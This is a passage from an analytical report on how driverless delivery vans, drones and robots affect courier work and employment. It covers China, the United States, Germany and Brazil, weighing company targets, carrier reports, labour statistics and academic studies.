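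| International Transport Forum: robots do 3.9 percent of a city's parcel work, drones almost none | 2024, with no target year | Intergovernmental body, with funding from the Korean transport ministry | Similar shares in a European city where the machines are affordable |
| FAA: deliveries under Part 108 one to two years after the final rule | July 2026 | Responsible for meeting the schedule | A paid delivery under the new rule within two years |
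| McKinsey: six measures cut parcel costs by 25 to 50 percent | September 2017 | Sells advice to carriers | Savings of that size in carriers' accounts |

JD.com's target is a plan to buy machines, so the company could meet it by spending enough money, even if the vans ran half empty. The target also depends heavily on definitions. Most of the 3 million robots may well work in warehouses, as most of Amazon's million do, and "vehicles" could include carts that never leave a warehouse yard.

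A million autonomous vans would be 18 times China's present fleet. Reaching that number in five years would take growth of 79 percent a year, which is slower than in the past year, when the fleet nearly doubled. So it is conceivable for the country as a whole, but much harder to believe for one company.

The million vans in such a fleet could carry about 13 percent of China's postal items in 2030 if each moved 100 parcels a day, as ZTO's do. Each would have to move about 640 a day to reach 80 percent. These estimates use the 290 billion items that China's postal plan projects for that year, as People's Daily reports, or about 795 million a day, including some that aren't parcels. The 100,000 drones would add only 0.25 percent if each made 20 deliveries a day. Nearly all the van parcels would presumably still go to stations, so even complete success wouldn't fulfil McKinsey's forecast of delivery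 to the recipient.

Amazon's target is much clearer, because it is easy to tell whether a package arrived by drone. It also looks very hard to reach. Amazon would need to make about 1.4 million drone deliveries a day, more than 300 times its average pace in early 2026. That means more than quadrupling its volume every year for four years.

Amazon would also need almost 1,200 sites, about 110 times as many as it had in August, if each made 1,150 deliveries a day. The FAA's 2026 assessment covers sites up to that level, and busier ones need further noise analysis. The company is extending the service to nearly 500 American cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*), but that includes cities where only some residents can order. Even if Amazon reached 500 million deliveries, all in the United States, they would equal only about 2 percent of the country's 2025 parcel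 volume.

The International Transport Forum was the most careful about interpreting its numbers. It simulated a day of freight and passenger traffic in an artificial mid-sized European city based on greater Dublin, and assigned each load to the preferred vehicle that could handle its weight and distance. The simulation left out costs and assumed that the machines could compete on price. That assumption was generous, since the Forum also cites an estimate that an Amazon drone delivery could cost as much as $62. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit than a prediction, which makes the low shares more striking.

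However, the Forum's model doesn't include large autonomous vans that restock pick-up stations. The Forum thought machines would suit such trips, but it didn't simulate them because it was studying the last metres of a delivery. Restocking stations is the use that has grown fastest in China. A city could therefore match the Forum's figures for robots and drones that deliver to the door while driverless vans moved a large share of its parcels to stations.

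The FAA's estimate is modest and will be easy to check, but the agency has missed one deadline for this rule by almost a year. McKinsey's 2017 figure has held up best so far. The savings that carriers now report from lockers and pick-up shops fall within its range, though these are the carriers' own estimates and cover only one of the six measures. Unlike the 80 percent forecast, it was an estimate of how much a measure could save, not of how many carriers would adopt it.

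## What happens to couriers' work when part of the route is automated?

Managers in China who use driverless vans for shuttle runs report that couriers spend less time ferrying parcels and more time delivering and collecting them. A carrier could then end up with fewer couriers or more parcels for each one, depending on how fast demand grows. Nearly all the workplace evidence comes from companies that use the vans, and none of these companies compares its results with those of similar outlets without vans.

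### Less labour per parcel, more parcels

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, analyse work as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks. It also lowers costs, and if lower prices attract more customers, firms need more people for the tasks that remain. Over time, firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines.

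Displacement and demand fit into a short formula. Suppose labour per parcel falls by a share s and the price falls by a share p. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which parcel volume grows for each 1 percent off the price. Employment then changes by the factor:

(1 − s)(1 + e·p)

If a carrier needs 40 percent less labour per parcel, cuts its price by 15 percent and faces an elasticity of 1, employment falls to 0.6 × 1.15 = 0.69 of its old level. About 31 percent of the jobs disappear. To keep them all, volume would have to grow by two-thirds, which takes an elasticity of about 4.4. (If demand compounds with each successive 1 percent price cut, 3.1 is enough.)

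Even a demand elasticity of 3.1 looks too high, because delivery is a small part of what shoppers pay. On a €30 order that includes €3 for delivery, a 15 percent cut in the delivery price saves the shopper 45 cents, or 1.5 percent of the total. At an elasticity of 3.1, that saving would make people order two-thirds more, which is hard to imagine.

Courier employment falls more when automation barely lowers the delivery price. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the threat to jobs comes less from "brilliant" machines than from "so-so" ones, which replace people without saving much money. In the example, employment would fall by 39 percent if the price fell by 2 percent, but by 22 percent if the price fell by 30 percent.

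Parcel volume also grows for reasons unrelated to automation. China's rose by 13.7 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua, and at that rate it would grow by two-thirds in four years. *Logistics growth driven by smart systems* (Luo, 2026) gives a forecast of about 214 billion parcels for 2026, an increase of only 7.6 percent. At that slower rate, growing by two-thirds would take seven years. A carrier whose volume grew that much could cut labour per parcel by 40 percent over the seven years and keep its headcount steady, but it would still employ fewer couriers than it would have without automation.

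### What the carriers report

The YTO outlet in Foshan is the best-documented workplace. Its couriers used to carry parcels on electric three-wheelers to a station 3 km away, and 1,000 parcels took at least two trips. According to *无人车打开末端配送新空间，驶入佛山街头巷尾* (张, 2026), a report on driverless vans in the city, the outlet bought one with six cubic metres of space in August 2025. A year later the outlet estimated that costs had fallen by 30 percent and couriers had saved 40 percent of their time.

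News reports differ on what these percentages measure. Guangming Daily describes the 40 percent as a cut in couriers' time, while China Daily and 张 limit it to the time couriers spend going back and forth. If shuttling took four hours of a ten-hour day, as Neolix's founder estimates for couriers in general, a 40 percent cut in that time would free 1.6 hours, or 16 percent of the day rather than 40 percent. The reports also differ on the 30 percent, which China Daily applies to short-distance transfers and 张 to the outlet's overall last-mile cost.

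The formula gives a much smaller loss of employment when s is 16 percent instead of 40. If the price cut shrinks in proportion, to 6 percent, and the elasticity is still 1, employment falls by 11 percent.

Meituan reports a smaller change in output. Li Da, operations director of its driverless-vehicle division, told People's Daily in 2025 that couriers' average monthly deliveries had risen by 10 percent in a year and that their earnings were up by several hundred yuan. If couriers worked the same hours, labour per delivery fell by about 9 percent. But Li compared one year with the next, so the increase may partly reflect more orders, longer shifts or better dispatching.

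Li's figures also suggest that couriers earned more because they made more deliveries, not because Meituan paid more for each one. At an unchanged rate per delivery, 10 percent more deliveries would add RMB 700 to 900 a month for a big-city courier earning RMB 7,000 to 9,000, which fits the "several hundred yuan" increase.

Zhang Hao, who runs SF Express's operations in Shenzhen and neighbouring Dongguan, says that 80 vans can do work that would otherwise take 35 people and 35 shuttle vehicles, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission. That is less than half a worker per van. Zhang doesn't say how many people SF employed on these routes before, or what happened to them.

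### Scaling up SF's ratio

If SF's ratio held for all 55,000 driverless vans in China, they would do the tasks of about 24,000 workers. Other managers claim far more per van. The Hubei manager quoted by Xinhua said each one does the work of two drivers, and Luo reports that ZTO's hub in Tonglu, in eastern China, puts the figure at roughly three.

| Where the ratio comes from | Workers' tasks per van | All 55,000 vans | 33,000 last-mile vans |
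|---|---|---|---|
| SF Express, Shenzhen | 0.44 | 24,000 | 14,000 |
| Sorting centre, Hubei | 2 | 110,000 | 66,000 |
| ZTO hub, Tonglu | 3 | 165,000 | 99,000 |

Differences in the work the vans do may explain part of the gap. Tonglu's vans can operate around the clock, which covers three eight-hour shifts. The Hubei vans go to distant villages, so each trip replaces a long drive. SF's vans in Shenzhen may make shorter trips or replace larger vehicles.

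Even 24,000 could be too high. If SF's vans move 72,000 parcels a day, that is about 2,060 for each of the 35 workers they replace. ZTO's average van carries only about 100 a day. If every van in China carried that few, all 55,000 would do the work of roughly 2,700 such workers. But Liu's estimate of the labour saved, almost one driver's wage per last-mile van, implies about 33,000 workers. So 24,000 is a plausible middle estimate, but it could be several times too high or too low.

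It also counts tasks, and automating a task doesn't always eliminate a job. China Daily reports that self-driving vans in rural Xinjiang go to villages that receive too few parcels for ordinary delivery to be profitable, so drivers may never have made some of those trips. Yicai Global's *Chinese Couriers Deploy Self-Driving Vans Amid Lunar New Year Labor Shortage* describes carriers that used vans while many workers were away for the holiday in early 2025.

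The Foshan outlet did reduce its hiring. It used to take on temporary workers and rent vehicles before the autumn shopping festival Double 11, when volumes double. Now it sends the van out more often, 张 reports. This reduces employment even if no permanent courier leaves, and the people who would have been hired may never learn that the van is the reason they weren't.

### What couriers do with the saved time

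The couriers quoted in the Chinese press like the vans. Wang Kangkang, who loads the van in Foshan, told China Daily that using it is "much easier than making the trip myself on a three-wheeler". Zhang Fan, the Shenzhen courier who no longer makes four long trips a day to fetch his parcels, says he can now concentrate on deliveries, talk to customers and collect outgoing parcels.

These accounts are believable, since few people would miss riding the same road eight times a day. But both come from articles that present the vans as a success, and such articles are less likely to feature a courier who had lost shifts to a van. Zhang is also something of a public face for the industry, because he delivered China's 180 billionth parcel of 2025.

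Managers mostly expect couriers to spend the time saved on collections and door delivery. At the Tonglu hub, vans carry parcels to stations and couriers take them on to customers. The hub's manager, Tang Rong, told 国际商报, in *看科技如何重构快递服务新生态* (2025), that the share of parcels delivered to the door had risen by more than 30 percent. It isn't clear whether Tang meant percent or percentage points. If the share started at 20 percent, for example, a 30 percent increase would bring it to 26 percent, while a 30-point increase would bring it to 50 percent.

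Other suggestions for couriers' new roles are vaguer. A planning director at SF told People's Daily that couriers could move into management and into coordinating production with sales. Experts cited by the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission propose customer service and vehicle maintenance. Neither source reports how many couriers have moved into these jobs.

In Foshan, the van has also begun to take over some of the work that was supposed to fill the time it freed for couriers. The outlet's manager wants couriers to collect more parcels, but the van now makes timed stops at small businesses, where staff load outgoing parcels themselves. The outlet also plans to run the van at night and use it to carry goods for supermarkets and cake shops between parcel runs. These uses make sense for the outlet because it has already paid for the van, but they leave door delivery as the main task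 that couriers can expand into.

Shopping platforms may have a reason to pay for that extra door delivery. *The Value of Last-Mile Delivery in Online Retail* found that sales and customer spending rose on Alibaba's platform as its logistics company, Cainiao, added home delivery at pick-up stations in 2021. But Alibaba gets those extra sales, while a local outlet gets only a fee for each parcel. If that fee is the same whether a parcel is left at a station or carried upstairs, the outlet has little reason to have its couriers deliver to the door.

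### Pay by the parcel

Reporting from outside the companies that own the vans makes the job look harsher. *每单赚7毛，20分钟被扣30元* (冯, 2026) follows He Xiao, a courier in a county town in Guangdong who earns just under RMB 0.8 per parcel. One morning the system fined him RMB 30 in 20 minutes: RMB 10 after a customer asked him to leave a parcel on a rack downstairs, and RMB 20 for a false delivery record on an item the customer had already received and was sending back. When he rang, the customer said they had never complained.

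To make up the RMB 30, He had to work another hour and deliver to 30 to 40 more households. His deductions for September came to RMB 738.68, or about 25 hours of deliveries at that pace. Other couriers told Feng that fines had become more frequent in the past year or two, after an assessment page appeared in their work app. In a widely reported case in Hangzhou, the carrier's headquarters denied that ordinary enquiries count as complaints.

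Franchised outlets are under financial pressure too. Headquarters pay them a fee for each parcel they deliver, and the outlets pay couriers out of that money. *一位快递老板选择在“双11”节前卖掉经营了22年的网点* (赵, 2026) describes an owner who decided to sell a 22-year-old outlet after headquarters cut the fee by another RMB 0.05.

Automated vans handle only about 0.7 percent of express deliveries, according to 第一财经, so they can hardly be the cause of this pressure across the industry. But the pressure does affect who benefits from the vans. A logistics company in Shandong with more than 20 vans told Xinhua that its delivery cost had fallen from RMB 0.15 to RMB 0.05 a parcel. A fee cut like the one in 赵's report would cancel half of that saving before any of it reached a courier.

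He Xiao's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more a courier on piece rates might earn with a van. Suppose a courier works ten hours, six of them at the customers' end, and delivers 37 or 38 parcels in each of those six. At RMB 0.8 a parcel, the courier earns RMB 180 a day. If a van frees 1.6 hours and there are enough parcels to fill them, the courier delivers 27 percent more and earns RMB 228.

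If the outlet then lowers the rate to RMB 0.63, the courier again earns RMB 180 a day but spends 1.6 hours climbing stairs instead of riding a three-wheeler. In general, when daily output rises by a share g, daily pay stays the same if the rate falls by a share g/(1 + g). Neither the Foshan nor the Tonglu reports give piece rates from before and after the vans arrived, so it is impossible to tell how outlets and couriers have divided the gain.

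Research on other kinds of automation gives some reason for concern. *Quantitative and Qualitative Implications of AI Adoption for HRM* (Bostan, Morariu and Lazăr, 2026) reviewed 200 studies of artificial intelligence in last-mile delivery and personnel management. It found faster delivery and lower costs, but also closer surveillance of workers and less freedom over how they do the job. Algorithmic scheduling also reduced overtime by 10 to 15 percent, which gives couriers more rest but less overtime pay.

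However, the technologies in the review are mainly software for planning routes, forecasting demand and recognising parcels, and none of its six categories covers driverless vehicles. Its findings fit the automated fines that He describes much better than the vans. For now, a Chinese courier is far more likely to work under software that assigns penalties than alongside a driverless van.

### Loading, supervision and repair

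Li Tiegang, an economist at Shandong University quoted in China Daily, expects the vans to create jobs in operations, maintenance and dispatch. Some of this work already exists. Neolix employs remote supervisors for its vans in Foshan, inspects the vans before they leave, assesses the risks of each route and runs emergency drills. China Daily (2025) reports that a Shenzhen bus company has set up a rescue centre for broken-down vans.

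Supervising the vans won't replace many of the lost driving tasks. If each supervisor oversees ten vans, 55,000 vans need 5,500 supervisors per shift, or 23 percent of the 24,000 workers in the SF-based estimate. If each oversees thirty, the vans need about 1,800. They will need fewer supervisors as they get better at driving.

Loading the vans also takes workers, but much of that work isn't new. In Foshan, couriers load the van and station staff empty it, as they presumably did with the three-wheelers. In Juye, two sorters fill J&T's five vans, or 0.4 sorters per van. If those jobs were new, they would offset almost all of SF's saving of 0.44 workers per van. But the sorters probably handled parcels before the vans came too, and SF's ratio may already allow for loading.

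The new jobs may also go to people other than the current couriers, in other places. 齐鲁晚报 reports that the manufacturer handles breakdowns and accidents in Juye, so repair work goes to its own staff or contractors. A supervisor can monitor a van from another city. Retraining could help some couriers move into the new jobs, and JD.com plans to work with 120 schools to teach robot maintenance, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *JD.com founder says robots could replace all 700,000 delivery workers* (2026).

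New kinds of work can take decades to employ many people. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. But titles added between 2000 and 2018 accounted for only 9.9 percent of labour in 2018. New occupations therefore grow too slowly to help a courier who loses shifts this year. Research cited in the same paper also found that new work tends to appear in dense places with many skilled workers.

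### When customers can choose a robot

Whether couriers keep door delivery may depend on whether customers prefer them to robots. *Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined this using records from 32 of Cainiao's pick-up stations on Chinese university campuses, where students could collect a parcel or use an app to book delivery by a courier or a robot vehicle. Between January and November 2024, students booked delivery for 241,517 parcels, choosing robots for 57 percent and couriers for the rest.

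The researchers, one of whom works at Alibaba, estimated how the choice varied with the parcel, the weather and the student. Students were 11.5 percentage points more likely to choose a robot for contraceptives, lingerie and sex toys, possibly because people feel less embarrassed in front of a machine.

The other two effects, those of parcel value and weather, are weak. Doubling a parcel's value raised the probability of choosing a robot by less than one percentage point. The paper's summary gives a 0.97 percent higher likelihood for each 1 percent increase in value, which is a misreading of the regression, since it uses the logarithm of the value. Rain, snow or extreme temperatures lowered the probability by 1.6 percentage points, but that effect disappeared when the researchers compared each student's choices only with one another.

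Price mattered much more. Four stations changed a fee during the study, and Li and colleagues compared each with stations that didn't.

| Fee change at one station | Change in probability of choosing a robot |
|---|---|
| Courier, from RMB 2 to RMB 1 | −27 points |
| Courier, from RMB 1 to free | −20 points |
| Robot, from RMB 1.5 to RMB 2.5 | −15 points |
| Robot, from RMB 2.2 to RMB 2.8 | −1 point |

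Each estimate comes from a single station, so a local event could have distorted it. The two robot results also differ widely, even after allowing for the size of the fee increase. The comparison leaves out students who collected their parcels themselves because the fee rose. Even so, in three of the four cases a change of RMB 1 (about 14 US cents) mattered more than everything the researchers measured about the parcel or the weather.

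Students also tended to repeat their previous choice. Compared with new customers, those who had chosen a courier last time were about 50 percentage points less likely to choose a robot, and those who had chosen a robot were about 25 percentage points more likely to do so again. Li and colleagues interpret this as habit, but it could equally reflect lasting differences between students, such as how far they live from where the robot stops.

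Couriers can therefore keep some customers who have a choice, but many will switch for a small saving. Campuses are also an easy place for robots because the customers are young and a station is nearby. The study didn't test whether people would pay more for someone to carry a heavy box upstairs, where couriers have the clearest advantage.

The stations handled 7.45 million parcels, and students collected about 97 percent of them in person. A robot on these campuses may often save a student a walk without taking a delivery from a courier. *Value of Autonomous Last-mile Delivery* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of three universities, found that the benefits of robot delivery shrank when customers had to pay for it.

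## Has courier employment fallen, and is automation the cause?

The American courier industry has almost twice as many jobs as in 2016, and employment has grown nearly as fast as parcel volume. Employment fell in the second half of 2025 but was rising again by October 2026. Driverless vehicles are far too rare in the United States to have caused the fall. In China they may have taken over the work of tens of thousands of people, but parcel volume there has grown so quickly that total employment may have risen anyway.

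### Jobs and parcels in the United States

The US courier and messenger industry gained 17,000 jobs in October 2026 and 71,000 since February, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The industry then had 1,107,400 employees, by the preliminary count in the bureau's *Couriers and Messengers*. The industry includes private carriers and local delivery firms but not the US Postal Service.

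Those monthly figures leave out the self-employed. An annual series that includes people who run an unincorporated business allows a comparison with 2016. *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives 677,900 jobs for that year. The later figures below come from applying FRED's revised index to the 2017 job count.

| Year | Courier and messenger jobs | Parcels | Jobs per million parcels |
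|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 678,000 | 11.5 billion | 59 |
| 2019 | 883,000 | | |
| 2022 | 1,301,000 | | |
| 2024 | 1,318,000 | | |
| 2025 | 1,312,000 | 23.1 billion | 57 |

Labour per parcel fell by about 4 percent in nine years. The parcel counts, from Pitney Bowes, include parcels that postal workers deliver, so the ratio understates private carriers' labour per parcel in both years. If the Postal Service's share of parcels has shrunk, private carriers' labour per parcel has fallen by more than 4 percent. Still, the data show nothing like the collapse that would have followed if machines had taken over most deliveries.

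Official productivity figures give even less sign of automation. Output per hour in the industry fell by 4.3 percent in 2024 and 8.5 percent in 2025. In 2025 hours worked rose by 2.2 percent, while output fell by 6.5 percent. But the bureau generally measures output as revenue adjusted for price changes, so it can fall while the number of parcels rises, for example if customers switch from express to cheaper services. Labour costs per unit of output rose by 27 percent over the two years, which gives carriers a reason to automate in future but doesn't show that they already have.

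Courier employment fell 3 percent between August and December 2025, from 1,154,700 to 1,119,300, according to FRED's *All Employees, Couriers and Messengers*. About half of the drop came in November, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a loss of 18,000 jobs. The figures are adjusted for the usual Christmas hiring, so they can show a November loss if carriers hire fewer seasonal workers than normal, even if they dismiss no one. The bureau has since revised the whole series, so the December total can't be compared directly with the 1,107,400 for October 2026.

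### Who the statistics leave out

Well under half of the courier industry's workers deliver parcels. In 2025 the industry employed 398,540 light truck drivers, the official name for people who drive delivery vans, and 19,090 couriers and messengers. The rest of the workforce includes sorters, loaders, dispatchers and managers, so an automated sorting centre can reduce employment in the industry without affecting delivery rounds.

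Most delivery drivers work outside the courier industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* puts the number of light truck drivers at about 1.08 million in 2024. Courier firms employed 37 percent of them, retailers and wholesalers employed another 30 percent, and 7 percent were self-employed. An earlier bureau survey, which covered only employees, found 1,003,960 in May 2023. The 2024 figure is almost the same without the self-employed, so the apparent increase of 76,000 comes from including them.

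Platform couriers are harder to count. The payroll survey misses them if they are self-employed. The annual series counts jobs rather than hours, so someone who delivers for two hours on a Saturday may count as much as a full-time driver. If a robot takes half of that person's orders, the number of jobs stays the same.

Subcontracting can also distort counts of courier jobs, as it seems to in New York. The NYC Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, collected workplace-safety reports from last-mile depots. The depots that reported had the equivalent of 9,070 full-time workers in 2022 and 7,277 in 2024, a fall of 20 percent. Over roughly the same period, deliveries in the city rose from 2.3 million to 2.5 million a day. The fall in workers is weak evidence of automation, because the depots that reported changed from year to year and the figures may omit many drivers. Amazon's depots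 reported no injuries to delivery workers, probably because its drivers work for subcontractors. A broader estimate for the city's e-commerce industry found 45,400 workers in 2024, 84 percent more than in 2014.

Amazon's subcontracted drivers should appear in the national statistics, since they are on the subcontractors' payrolls. If UPS loses a million parcels a day to Amazon's network, UPS employs fewer people and dozens of these small firms employ more, but people still deliver every parcel.

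### How many jobs could the machines have replaced?

The number of machines in each country sets a rough limit on how much courier work they can be doing. The London rounds of 2016 delivered 118 items each, so a drone service making 16,000 deliveries a day does the work of at most about 140 rounds. The table uses this rate of 118 items per round for drones. For vans, it uses SF Express's ratio in Shenzhen of 0.44 workers per van.

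| Country | Autonomous deliveries or vehicles | Couriers' work replaced, at most or by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,000 to 16,000 drone deliveries a day | 85 to 140 rounds a day |
| United Kingdom | 26,000 drone deliveries a year at most | About one courier |
| Germany | Fewer than 1,000 driverless vans, on a generous assumption | Fewer than 440 workers |
| China | 55,000 driverless vans | About 24,000 workers, though possibly several times fewer or more |

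The American figure is less than 1 percent of the industry's gain in October alone. Even that is probably too high, because many of Walmart's drone customers would otherwise have gone to the shop themselves. Driverless delivery can therefore explain almost none of the change in courier employment in Britain, Germany or the United States.

In Germany, parcel volume rose from about 3.2 billion in 2016 to 4.3 billion in 2024. Employment could have fallen over that period only if each worker handled over a third more parcels. DHL announced in March 2025 that it would cut 8,000 jobs in its German post and parcel division that year, but it was trying to save more than €1 billion across the group, and the division also delivers letters, which are declining in number.

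China's parcel volume grew from 31.3 billion in 2016 to 199 billion in 2025, so employment could have stayed level even if labour per parcel had fallen by 84 percent. Pick-up stations and sorting machines probably account for much of any reduction in labour per parcel. Most driverless vans arrived after 2024, too late to have had much effect over the whole period.

### The job cuts at UPS

The largest recent cuts in the industry were at UPS, which had about 490,000 employees at the end of 2024. In January 2025 it agreed to reduce the volume it carried for Amazon, its biggest customer, by more than half by the second half of 2026. UPS considered much of that work unprofitable. In April it announced that it would cut 20,000 jobs and close 73 buildings. By October it had cut 34,000 operational jobs and 14,000 management jobs and closed 93 buildings. In January 2026 it said it would cut up to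 30,000 more operational jobs that year and close another 24 buildings in the first half.

The loss of Amazon's parcels accounts for a large part of this. UPS planned to give up about a million of them a day in 2025 and another million a day in 2026. With 250 delivery days a year and the industry's 57 jobs per million parcels a year, two million parcels a day support about 28,000 jobs. If the Postal Service carries 30 percent of American parcels, private carriers need about 81 jobs per million, and the estimate rises to 41,000. UPS's operational cuts for the two years come to as many as 64,000 jobs. On these rough numbers, the lost volume explains between two-fifths and two-thirds of those cuts.

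The other causes are hard to separate. Some of the closures result from the Amazon decision, because UPS needs fewer buildings when it handles fewer parcels. But the company has also been moving parcels from older buildings to ones with automated sorting, so a worker who loaded conveyor belts by hand in a closed building may have lost the job for both reasons. The 14,000 managers are a separate case, since most of them never sorted or delivered parcels.

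UPS offered buyouts to full-time drivers because it had fewer parcels for them to deliver. Driverless delivery played no visible part. UPS has experimented with drones and self-driving lorries, but it has no fleet of driverless vans that could do the work of thousands of couriers. The jobs that automation eliminated at UPS were in its sorting centres.

Many of the parcels that UPS gave up still need a courier. This may be why employment in the industry recovered in 2026 even as UPS planned further cuts, although the monthly figures don't show which firms did the hiring.

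### How to recognise an effect of driverless vans

An effect this small is hard to detect in national employment figures. A better test would compare labour per parcel in similar places with and without the vans. Suppose it fell by 8 percent in cities that opened their roads to the vans in 2025 and by 5 percent in comparable cities that opened theirs two years later. If labour per parcel would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups, the vans reduced it by about 3 percent.

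China is well suited to such a study because its cities have admitted the vans at different times. The researcher would need data on hours worked, including those of subcontractors and temporary staff, because carriers can cut those hours without dismissing an employee. If the vans are the cause, hours should start to fall after they arrive, and fall most among people who drive between depots and stations. If sorters lose just as many hours, sorting machines are a more likely cause.

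The effect of autonomous vans on courier employment is hard to measure because cities that admit them early may differ from the rest. For example, carriers there may already be short of drivers, and employment might have fallen anyway. No known study has isolated this effect. Evidence from individual outlets, such as the one in Foshan that stopped hiring temporary workers before a shopping festival, is consistent with an effect but can't show how large it is.

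### What happened when Brazilian restaurants adopted a delivery platform

The closest thing to such a study is Plotkin (2026), *Digital Adoption, Labor Demand, and Worker Earnings*, which concerns an app rather than a machine. Plotkin examined restaurants in Brazil that joined a large online-delivery platform. The platform expanded region by region, so Plotkin could match each restaurant that joined with a similar one in a region where no platform was available yet. Plotkin also linked the platform's data to official records of employers and their workers to follow workers after they left a restaurant.

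In theory the platform could have raised or lowered employment at these restaurants. A restaurant needs fewer dining-room staff when customers order in, but if it reaches more customers, it sells more meals and needs more cooks. Much the same opposing forces appear in the formula for couriers' employment.

On average, the first force was stronger. One year after joining, restaurants had 6 percent fewer in-house workers than matched restaurants. The number of cooks stayed the same, and each hour lost by other staff corresponded to an hour worked by a platform courier. Restaurants with few other businesses nearby have less passing trade. Their workforce grew by 6 percentage points more than that of restaurants in dense areas, mainly because they hired more cooks.

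The people who already worked at these restaurants lost little. After a year they earned about 1.5 percent less and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have a formal job, meaning one registered with the authorities. Of those who left, 75 percent had found another formal job by the fifth quarter after their employer joined.

Workers at restaurants that hadn't joined fared worse. Plotkin looked at places where the share of restaurants on the platform within one kilometre jumped. Restaurants there that stayed off the platform were 5 percentage points more likely to close within a year. Their workers earned 6.6 percent less and were 3.8 percentage points less likely to be employed. In a summary for the World Bank's Development Impact blog, Plotkin notes that 8 percent of the exposed restaurants joined within a year, close to the usual 10 percent, which makes it less likely that the results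 arose because only failing restaurants stayed off the platform.

When a restaurant joined the platform, its workers lost earnings equal to 6.2 percent of its previous wage bill, and workers at competing restaurants lost earnings equal to 19.5 percent of that same bill. About three-quarters of the loss therefore fell on workers whose employers had not joined. Under the study's main assumptions, platform couriers gained more than both groups lost.

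Unlike the others, this last result does not carry over to automated delivery. The Brazilian restaurants replaced some of their workers with platform couriers, who earned money for the deliveries. When driverless vans replace couriers, a few supervisors and mechanics gain work, but the rest of the saved wages goes to carriers, shoppers or the firms that make the vans. Without the platform couriers' earnings, the net result in Brazil would have been a loss of about 26 percent of the wage bill.

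The losses at competing restaurants are more relevant. If an outlet with driverless vans can collect parcels from local shops more cheaply, it may win those shops' business from an outlet without them, whose couriers then lose work. A researcher who compared only the two outlets' headcounts might conclude that the vans had raised employment, because the first outlet would be growing. Counting every courier in the area would be better.

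It is harder to say whether displaced couriers would find work as quickly as the restaurant workers did. Brazil's restaurant industry is large, and only some restaurants joined at a time. Couriers who lose shifts to an automated van today can probably find another carrier that still needs drivers, but that will be harder if most carriers buy the vans within a few years of one another.

### What forecasters expected for drivers

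Forecasts of large job losses among drivers predate McKinsey's projection. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They put it at 69 percent for light truck drivers and 94 percent for couriers and messengers. They were estimating what would be technically possible, not how many jobs would disappear.

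In December 2016 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers took more account of the work drivers do besides driving. It estimated that automated vehicles threatened 20 to 60 percent of light truck drivers' jobs, compared with 80 to 100 percent of heavy truck drivers' jobs. There were about 827,000 light truck drivers in 2015, so between 165,000 and 496,000 of their jobs were threatened by this estimate. The council gave no date, so the estimate isn't strictly wrong, but the number of light truck drivers had grown by about a fifth by 2023.

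The government's routine projections were more accurate. *Job Outlook for Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* reproduces the one for 2016 to 2026, which put growth in delivery driver employment at 4 percent, or 59,300 jobs. By 2024, the official figure was already 110,000 above its 2016 level. Some of the difference may come from changes in how the bureau classifies jobs, but employment did grow, as projected.

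The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of light truck drivers would grow 7 percent from 2024 to 2034, from 1,079,800 to 1,158,600. It attributed the growth to online shopping and demand for faster delivery, and didn't mention driverless vehicles. In its newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, it again expects the growing volume of deliveries to support jobs.

These projections could be right even if automation reduces the labour needed per parcel. If parcel volume grew by 3 percent a year, it would be 34 percent higher after ten years. To handle that volume, a workforce 7 percent larger would have to use a fifth less labour per parcel. Automation could account for all of that reduction. The projections would be wrong if automation spread much faster than that, or if parcel volume stopped growing.

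Automation might reduce employment without many layoffs, because many drivers leave the occupation each year. The same source projects about 171,400 openings a year for delivery drivers of all kinds. Growth accounts for only 12,000 of them, and the other 159,000 or so replace people who retire or move to other occupations. If carriers stopped replacing these people, the workforce would shrink by about 10 percent a year without any dismissals.

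### JD.com's founder and the 700,000

On 21 June 2026, JD.com's founder, Liu Qiangdong (also known as Richard Liu), told a business forum that robots would make deliveries in future and that "there will be no need for delivery workers". He added that he didn't want JD.com's 700,000 employees to lose their jobs or income, according to TechNode's *JD.com founder says delivery workers will no longer be needed in future* (2026).

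He gave no date, so we can't say when the prediction will have failed. News reports also differ on who the 700,000 are. Canadian HR Reporter describes them all as delivery workers, but TechNode includes "other frontline employees". JD.com's warehouse workers face a different kind of automation, which is already much further along.

JD.com's response to the problem Liu described is the robot-maintenance training with 120 schools, which it calls the Nirvana Plan. Canadian HR Reporter cites a target of 10,000 workers over three years. That is only about 2 percent of the company's 500,000 blue-collar workers, and retraining all of them at that pace would take 150 years.

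Speeding up the training wouldn't be enough, because there won't be enough robots to occupy everyone who retrained. Even if JD.com reached its target of 3 million robots, each of 700,000 retrained employees would have only about four to look after, and robots that needed so much attention would hardly save any labour. If one technician could look after 50 robots, the fleet would need 60,000 technicians. JD.com has also launched a robot repair service, which it plans to extend from Beijing to more than 50 cities. This could employ some former couriers to service other companies' machines.

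Chinese law may slow dismissals. In April 2026 courts in Hangzhou ruled that an employer can't dismiss someone simply because artificial intelligence can do the job more cheaply. The principle would presumably help a JD.com courier with an employment contract more than a platform courier, and it doesn't oblige any company to replace people who leave.

### Are there too few couriers?

Companies that sell driverless vans instead point to a shortage of workers. "This is a labour story before it's a technology story," Will Zhao, executive president of the van maker Neolix, told Browning. Zhao argues that workforces are ageing, wages are rising and logistics firms can't find enough drivers. Neolix has therefore made Japan, South Korea and Europe priority markets, along with the Middle East and South-East Asia.

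If that is right, automated vans displace no couriers until they do more work than the missing couriers would have done. Suppose a carrier needs 100 couriers and can find only 90. If the vans do the work of five couriers, all 90 keep their jobs. If the vans do the work of 20, the carrier needs only 80 couriers and has ten too many.

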